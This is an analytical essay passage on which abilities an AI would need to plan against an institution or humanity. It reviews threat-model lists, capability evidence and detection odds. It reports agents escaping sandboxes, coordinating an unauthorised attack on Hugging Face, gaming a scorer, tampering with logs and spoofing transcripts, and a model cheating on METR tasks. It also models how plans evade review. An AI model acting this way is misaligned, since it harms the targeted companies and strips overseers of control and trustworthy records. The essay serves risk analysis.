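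Carlsmith sets three conditions. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as research, engineering, political strategy, hacking or persuasion. It does agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans towards its objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model predicts, about as well as people can, what would happen if the system gained more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo plans in this sense, but its model covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. An AI model that writes a business plan on request isn't an agentic planner unless it writes the plan to achieve something.

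Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, led a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that an AI would have to do four things: have extinction as its objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating once there were no people to support it.

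Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, lists seven required abilities. These include theory of mind, which is the ability to infer what people believe and want, and situational awareness, which is an AI's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether its current task is a test.

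The table compares the four lists. A dash means that a list has no separate entry.

| Requirement | Bostrom | Carlsmith | RAND | International report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning towards distant aims | Strategising | Agentic planning | – | Agentic capabilities |
| Influencing people | Social manipulation | Persuasion (one option) | Persuading people to help | Persuasion, theory of mind |
| Concealment | – | – | Hiding its actions | Deception, oversight evasion |
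| Understanding its own position | – | Strategic awareness | – | Situational awareness |
| Access to systems | Hacking | Hacking (one option) | Control of physical systems | – |
| Research and money | Intelligence amplification, technology research, economic productivity | Research, engineering, business strategy (options) | – | – |
| Continuing without support | – | – | Operating without people | Replication and adaptation |

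Influence over people is the only ability in every list, which makes sense because institutions are made up of people. The two recent lists add concealment. Bostrom's list of superpowers describes a system far stronger than everyone around it, which has less need to hide, whereas the international report focuses on systems that developers monitor and can still shut down.

None of the lists includes connecting knowledge across fields. The international report comes closest, adding that a system would have to use several abilities in combination, in sequence and over long periods. The lists also omit continual learning, and Carlsmith states that his argument doesn't assume it. If a system's opponents changed their tactics over several months, the system would still need some substitute for continual learning, such as accurate notes.

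None of these lists is an agreed standard. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control, or on the best warning signs.

### How the aim changes the requirements

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four capabilities on the team's list. Carlsmith's first condition requires a system to excel at only some of the tasks that bring power, and many smaller systems working together could meet it. He doesn't require human-level ability at every task. He deliberately set his three conditions low, so a system could meet them all and still pose little threat, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

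RAND's requirements are strict partly because extinction is an extreme outcome. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. His team judged that some people would probably survive even if every nuclear weapon were launched.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that anyone who wants control seldom needs to kill everybody. Its example is the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of a country of 9 million. The low death toll is misleading, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI would need something equivalent to that army. But the group's main point is right. Control is an easier aim than extinction,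 and a system that kept people working for it would not need RAND's last requirement, the ability to operate without them.

Plans with smaller aims need even fewer abilities. The purchasing system only has to get its way with one company, perhaps for just a year. It might succeed with a good understanding of a dozen managers and no knowledge of weapons or biology.

### The weakest step

A simple calculation shows how much an uneven system would suffer. Suppose a plan depends on five abilities, each of which works 90% of the time, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all five work is

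0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 59%

If one of the five abilities falls to 20% while the others stay at 90%, the plan's chance of success falls to 0.9⁴ × 0.2 = 13%. Raising the other four to 99% would increase it only to 19%. But if the system could hire someone who succeeded at the weak step 70% of the time, the chance would rise to 0.9⁴ × 0.7 = 46%. On these assumptions, a jagged system gains far more from finding help with its worst ability than from improving its best ones.

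These numbers are invented, and real failures are rarely independent. A system that misreads the mood of a board may choose both the wrong argument and the wrong moment. If each of the five abilities worked 90% of the time, the plan would succeed 90% of the time if they always failed together and 50% of the time if no two ever did. If one ability worked only 20% of the time, the plan couldn't succeed more often than that, however the failures were related. A serious weakness therefore matters even when multiplying the probabilities is the wrong method.

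Retries can change the result more than correlation does. If a failed step had no consequences, ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would produce at least one success 89% of the time, and the whole plan's chance of success would return to 59%. Mathematics works this way, because a model's failed attempts at a proof don't make the theorem any harder to prove.

An institution can respond to a failure. Suppose the company notices half of the failed attempts and ends the plan when it does. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of success, a 40% chance of failure and detection, and a 40% chance of leading to another attempt. The chance that success comes before detection is

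0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 33%

and the plan as a whole works 22% of the time. If the company noticed only one failure in ten, the plan would work 47% of the time. A weak ability is therefore a much bigger handicap against an alert institution than against an inattentive one.

Hiring has limits as well. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI with money could pay people to do whatever tasks it couldn't. But a lawyer who takes on part of the work may ask what it is for, and may tell someone. The system would also need to know enough law to recognise that it needed a lawyer and to tell good advice from bad. Outside help therefore reduces how deeply a system must know each field, but does much less to reduce the number of fields it has to understand a little.

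In comments on a written exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk, suggested that cutting the error rate at each step could have disproportionate effects on long chains of reasoning in fields such as management, strategy and persuasion. A system that is 99% reliable at each of 200 independent steps has a 13% chance of finishing without an error, and one that is 99.9% reliable has an 82% chance. If one underlying improvement made a system more reliable in every field, a plan that had nearly always failed could start to succeed fairly suddenly, while the system's scores would hardly change on separate tests where it already scored 99%.

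### Proving a theorem and changing the balance of power

In the same 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky said he could accept that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before AI ended the world, but he was much less comfortable with the idea that an AI might design nanomachinery before then. He called these "legitimately different orders of problem" and thought it was no coincidence that only designing nanomachinery could have a decisive effect on the world.

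The proof that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026 fits this view, since nobody's power depended on the distribution of primes. But it also fits Ngo's view. He had expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many office jobs and many types of science while remaining far less general than people assumed such work required. This had already happened with chess and Go.

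Yudkowsky's two problems may also differ less in the intelligence they require than in how easily a model can practise them. With accurate simulations and fast laboratories, a narrow system might master some kinds of design as well. A tool with no aims could then change the balance of power between the people who had it and the people who didn't. This would be a serious danger, but humans would be doing the planning.

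Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how readily ability carries over between kinds of problems. Ngo understood Yudkowsky to believe that very good theorem-proving and influencing the world are closer than most people think. Ngo doubted this because human and chimpanzee brains are similar and diverged recently. He thought humans achieved more mainly because of small adaptations and culture, which directed a general intelligence towards useful skills, so skill at one hard task needn't imply skill at others. Beth Barnes, another researcher who commented, objected that predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than living in a chimpanzee troop and doing science. If so, chimpanzees are a poor guide to what a system trained on science could do in politics.

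### One strong ability that supplies the others

Some people think a plan could start from a single exceptional ability. Bostrom's scheme allows for this, because a system very good at AI research might build its own social skills. *Superintelligence 8* adds several other routes. An extraordinarily persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it. An exceptionally productive one could earn the money to pay for what it lacked, and would then need only ordinary social skills.

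If this is right, a narrow system could be dangerous, and averages across many abilities would understate the risk. In the five-step example, the system would use its strong ability to raise its weak one well above 20% before the plan began.

Turning one ability into another is itself a task. A system has to recognise what it lacks, know what could supply it and judge whether it got what it needed. Deep Blue could not use its skill at chess to gain other abilities, because it had no model of anything else. *Superintelligence 8* similarly says that technology research would bring economic productivity, given "some basic ability to navigate the economy". A plan that seems to need only one exceptional ability therefore also needs moderate competence at planning, business and dealing with people. Language models come closer to this combination than chess computers did, because they already have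 some knowledge of nearly everything.

Using one ability to gain others also takes time, and a system that earned a fortune or greatly improved its own design would leave signs that people could investigate. Bostrom's superpowers are also relative, so a system that excels at AI research has no superpower if three competitors have equally good systems. The argument is strongest where one system gets far ahead before anyone notices, which depends on how fast AI can improve AI.

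### Many services and no planner

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that broad capability doesn't require a system with a plan of its own. He describes a growing collection of AI services, each performing a bounded task. One of the tasks is to develop new services, so the collection can eventually cover almost anything people want done. He calls this model comprehensive AI services.

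Suppose a client wants to build a factory. One service could propose designs, another could estimate their costs and a third could look for faults, while people chose between the options. Together, the services would do the work of a general intelligence, but none of them would aim to get the factory built. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe. A translator may need broad knowledge of the world to choose the right word, but its only task is to translate the text. On this view, learning could transfer widely, and systems could connect facts from many fields, without any system developing the agentic planning and strategic awareness in Carlsmith's account.

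He also thinks collusion between systems would be fragile. If services compete and some criticise the others' work, a scheme that depends on many of them staying silent should be easy to disrupt. In the earlier calculation, each extra participant adds another step that can fail.

Carlsmith's definitions allow many parts to form a planner, even if none of them plans by itself. For example, if one service sets tasks for the others and revises those tasks based on the results, the services together may pursue an aim that none of them has individually. Drexler accepts that the conditions for avoiding such behaviour need more study. He also warns that advanced services could empower malicious people and make it easier to build dangerous agents.

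Customers' preferences are a further problem for Drexler's model. A client who had to coordinate forty services would probably pay for another one to run them. Drexler argued that general agents offer no compelling value over services, but developers now spend heavily on training agents to carry out long tasks on a computer. He can answer that these agents are still products that work on tasks people give them, and he always counted such agents as services. So the market has gone against his prediction about what people would want, but not clearly against his claim that a capable system needn't have aims beyond its task.

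### Intelligence and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that intelligence is not the same as power, and that institutions can limit an intelligent system's power. If they are right, a system could have every mental ability in the four lists and still be unable to carry out its plan.

Carlsmith, who is much more worried than they are, gives an example that supports their view. Chimpanzees are far more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them. He adds that a lone person with no education or equipment would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human power comes from groups, tools and accumulated knowledge as well as from intelligence. The example shows that intelligence alone isn't enough, but an AI could use the other three too.

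*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that an attacker's success depends on its power relative to others. North Korea has more than 50 nuclear bombs by some estimates, and with its present weapons it might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is a pariah that ranks 178th in income per head, because other countries are stronger. The essay concedes that a lone superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed, but argues that people would probably survive one if defenders had more AI working for them than attackers did. It also questions whether attackers are usually limited by a lack of intelligence. Attacks such as Pearl Harbor did not serve the attackers' aims, so better judgement might have stopped them from attacking.

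The comparison with North Korea has weaknesses. Other governments know where the country is and have watched it for decades, while an AI system that hid its aims might be inside the institutions meant to restrain it. Defenders also need AI they can trust. If every company's systems came from similar training and shared a flaw, having more of them might add little protection. The essay itself warns that institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves, and that AI may not help attackers and defenders equally.

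Its argument about detection is stronger. Someone who wants a dangerous answer from a model has to get past its refusals only once, but has to escape notice with every query. If reviewers had an independent 1% chance of noticing each action, a plan with 300 actions would go unnoticed only 5% of the time. Like the earlier calculation, this one can mislead, because reviewers with a blind spot might miss all 300. It still gives institutions a reason to use several kinds of review.

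Institutions also decide how much power a system starts with. According to the international report, the risk depends partly on the system's surroundings, including how critical the processes it works with are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Suppose the weak step in the five-step plan, with its 20% chance, was getting access to the company's accounts. If the company had already given the system that access, the step would always succeed and the plan's chance would rise from 13% to 66%, with no change in the system's abilities. If the company instead required approval from two people, and the same system had an independent 20% chance of persuading each of them, the plan's chance would fall to under 3%.

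Drexler and the international report disagree about whether companies will hold back such permissions. Drexler thinks competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, while the report expects competition to put pressure on safeguards that are expensive or slow. Both could be right about different decisions. A board that chooses a main supplier once a year loses little by keeping that choice for itself. A company that places thousands of orders a day can't have two people approve each one, and the permission to place them may be most of what the purchasing system needs.

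## How current systems measure against those abilities

The purchasing system would have to follow a plan for months, win over managers, get into accounts and adjust when people resisted. Researchers mostly test these abilities one at a time, using different models and standards, and usually with nobody working against the model. A system could therefore do well on every test and still fail to carry out the plan.

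### Long tasks

A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model's horizon at 50% and 80% success, based on more than a hundred software tasks.

Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation. People do the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes. Each model then attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Such a curve can be written as

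P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 1. The model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 4 hours and 90% of the time on tasks of 1 hour 47 minutes, but 99% of the time only on tasks shorter than 10 minutes. A long 50% horizon is useful to a programmer, who can throw away the failures. It is worth much less in a plan where one failed step alerts the security staff.

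*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a new set of tasks and gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, though a correction in March cut recent models' values by up to 20%. In May, METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring a horizon requires tasks long enough that the model often fails, and METR had too few of them.

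The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. METR averages the times of people's successful attempts at a task and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for the uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Taking people's failed attempts into account raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

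The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can also add different amounts of difficulty for an AI system. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for the AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rose steadily. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore added much less difficulty than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

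In June, METR (2026) had trouble measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on which attempts METR identified as cheating and how it counted them. For a plan against an institution, the cheating may matter more than the lack of a reliable estimate, since getting round a test's rules partly resembles evading oversight.

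Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less reliable data to study fields such as self-driving and computer use. It found much shorter horizons for operating a computer through its screen than for writing software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

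METR has since moved towards work that is harder to check. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, which included competing to train a small language model quickly and assessing conceptual arguments. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

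The failure at designing tests is relevant here because planning against an institution requires anticipating what it will do, just as designing a good test requires anticipating how a model might get round it.

### Work inside organisations

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. The first two rows of the table give these estimates. The last two rows are rough because they come from treating the tasks as three and six hours long and fitting the curve above.

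| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

By this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are less reliable because those horizons are much shorter than any task in the data.

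Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than forecasters project from METR's chart. He also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasters would predict. In his view, benchmarks overstate what models can do because tasks that software can grade are tidier than most work. He is right that the horizons are shorter, since two or three hours is well short of 16. The table also supports his claim of slow growth at 80% reliability, but it would not support a claim that progress is slow at every level of reliability. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as they came to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

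Success depended on the kind of work as well as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those for launching them, and 25% of those for writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that appeared finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

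Newer models have the same problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI staff do. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two named in the title, which lead Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, are more favourable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that on a test using real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. It probably gets some questions right every time and keeps missing others. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the score would imply 91% accuracy on a single attempt. An employer could learn which questions to check, but a system working alone might not identify them.

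These are all tasks that someone else chose and defined. In 2025, Anthropic tested something closer to management by letting a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into giving discounts. That model is old now, but the trial included customers who tried to take advantage of the model, which most tests of office work do not.

### Persuasion

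The evidence that AI can influence people is much stronger. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

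In the first two experiments, AI moved people's ratings about 14 points towards the proposal, compared with the control group. Ordinary members of the public moved them 4.7 points and professional canvassers 6.9. Elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, moved them 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the topics themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Many then returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect afterwards was 9.7 points, but the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in these two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

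The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were also very poor at noticing when their partner made things up.

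In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

Most of this influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

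A short-lived effect could be enough for a plan that needs only one signature. But the participants didn't know their persuaders, had little at stake and didn't consult anyone. A manager deciding whether to keep a purchasing system could ask colleagues, check the accounts or talk to someone she has trusted for years. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people with existing relationships, and experienced negotiators or politicians, might do better against AI than the people they tested. The researchers also gave the AI its aim and strategy. The purchasing system would have to work out for itself which manager to approach, what to say and when, without revealing why it was asking.

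### Opponents and physical action

Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them, tests some of these abilities. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 online games against people and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. Cicero linked a language model to a separate planning program, and its developers trained both for Diplomacy. It shows that a machine can combine conversation with strategy in a game with fixed rules when people design how the two connect. This is weak evidence that a general model could do the same against a regulator.

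Studies of language models in war games have mostly measured whether the models escalate conflicts, not how well they plan to win them. Models playing national governments have tended to escalate, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons, which is worrying if governments rely on them for advice. Escalation can also be a sign of bad planning, as when a model starts a war it can't win.

Experiments with robots show that what a model learns from the web, or from other robots' data, can help it act in the physical world. In 2023 Google DeepMind took a model pretrained on text and images from the web and trained it further to control a robot. The result, RT-2, succeeded 62% of the time in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for an earlier system without that pretraining. In the same year, DeepMind and other laboratories pooled data from 22 types of robot. A model trained on the pooled data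 succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. The robots mostly did simple jobs, such as picking up and moving objects, which are far easier than maintaining a power station.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a simulated company network with no staff defending it, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, though it did so in fewer than half of its attempts.

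In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation of their ability to exploit security flaws. Each agent was in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have isolated it from the others, but the agents coordinated the attack through a message board that nobody had authorised. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI to prepare it.

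Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the findings that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. They then spent several days jointly researching how to make the scorer accept cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR judged that their main motive was to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

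The agents did not hide the attack for long. By OpenAI's account, it took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its logs. If each action had an independent 0.01% chance of attracting attention, the chance that at least one would do so was 83%. But OpenAI took a week after the attack to identify the agents, so its staff weren't trying to stop them while it was going on.

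The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate on a large scale without anyone organising them. Drexler expected such collusion to be fragile. In an exchange quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the report, one agent did refuse and called another's actions malicious, but this did not stop the rest. The incident only partly contradicts Drexler, because his argument depended on different systems competing and checking one another. These agents came from one developer and were working on the same evaluation, so they had little reason to do either.

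The attack also combined several abilities. Agents broke into computers, did research together for days and interfered with the records people would use to judge them. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined had been spoofed. No single agent needed training in all of this, because each could share its discoveries with hundreds of others through the message board. The group came closer to being a planner, in Carlsmith's sense, than one would expect from the separate tests.

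However, the attack did not involve much of the wider plan. The agents' goal concerned the scorer of a test, and they didn't have to win over a board, manage money or understand the law. Most of the work was also in computer security, the field OpenAI was testing them in. The attack is therefore clearer evidence that agents can combine closely related skills than that they can connect distant fields.

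It is also unclear how much strategic awareness the attack required. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggested that the agents might have just been trying very hard to complete the task, and communicated and hid information because that helped. This explanation is plausible but not very reassuring, because Carlsmith's worry about power-seeking doesn't depend on the aim being ambitious. The essay, written by one of the three investigators, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

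Outsiders have to rely heavily on OpenAI for the facts. Redwood Research's version of the report (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report discloses. A commenter on LessWrong objected to the terms of access and wanted investigators to be as independent as the US National Transportation Safety Board. Six days is a short time to study 70,000 messages, especially when some of the records are false.

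The period after 20 July would have been the most informative about whether an agent could plan against an institution, because OpenAI could then revoke access, change its sandboxes and assign more people to the problem. In its account of research at the company, OpenAI reports that recorded work on safety and alignment rose by 77% from January to September, with faster growth after the incident. An agent capable of planning against OpenAI would have had to foresee such responses and continue despite them. The published findings don't show any agent doing that, and the containment would have made it hard to find out whether one could.

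The table rates how well the evidence establishes each ability under the conditions researchers tested or observed. Confidence that an ability would work against an alert institution should be lower than its rating in every row.

| Ability | Best evidence | Main gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks | METR's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours | Reliability; few tasks long enough to measure more | High |
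| Work inside an organisation | 46% success on OpenAI's 2–4 hour research tasks | Judgement; none of Hong's six models met the employee standard | Moderate for tasks, low for management |
| Persuasion | Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments | Strangers, text only, low stakes; the effect fades | High |
| Computer intrusion | The attack on Hugging Face | Agents left a long trail; the 32-step test had no defenders | High |
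| Concealment | Altered records in the same incident | People discovered the attack within days | Moderate |
| Coordination between agents | About 700 agents in one attack | One developer's agents, with a shared task | High |
| Strategy against opponents | Cicero's results in Diplomacy | Fixed rules and training for one game | Low for general models |
| Physical action | Transfer from web data and other robots | Mostly simple jobs with objects | Low |
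| Combining distant abilities against an institution that responds | The attack on Hugging Face, in part | Related skills, a narrow aim and little opposition from OpenAI during the attack | Low |
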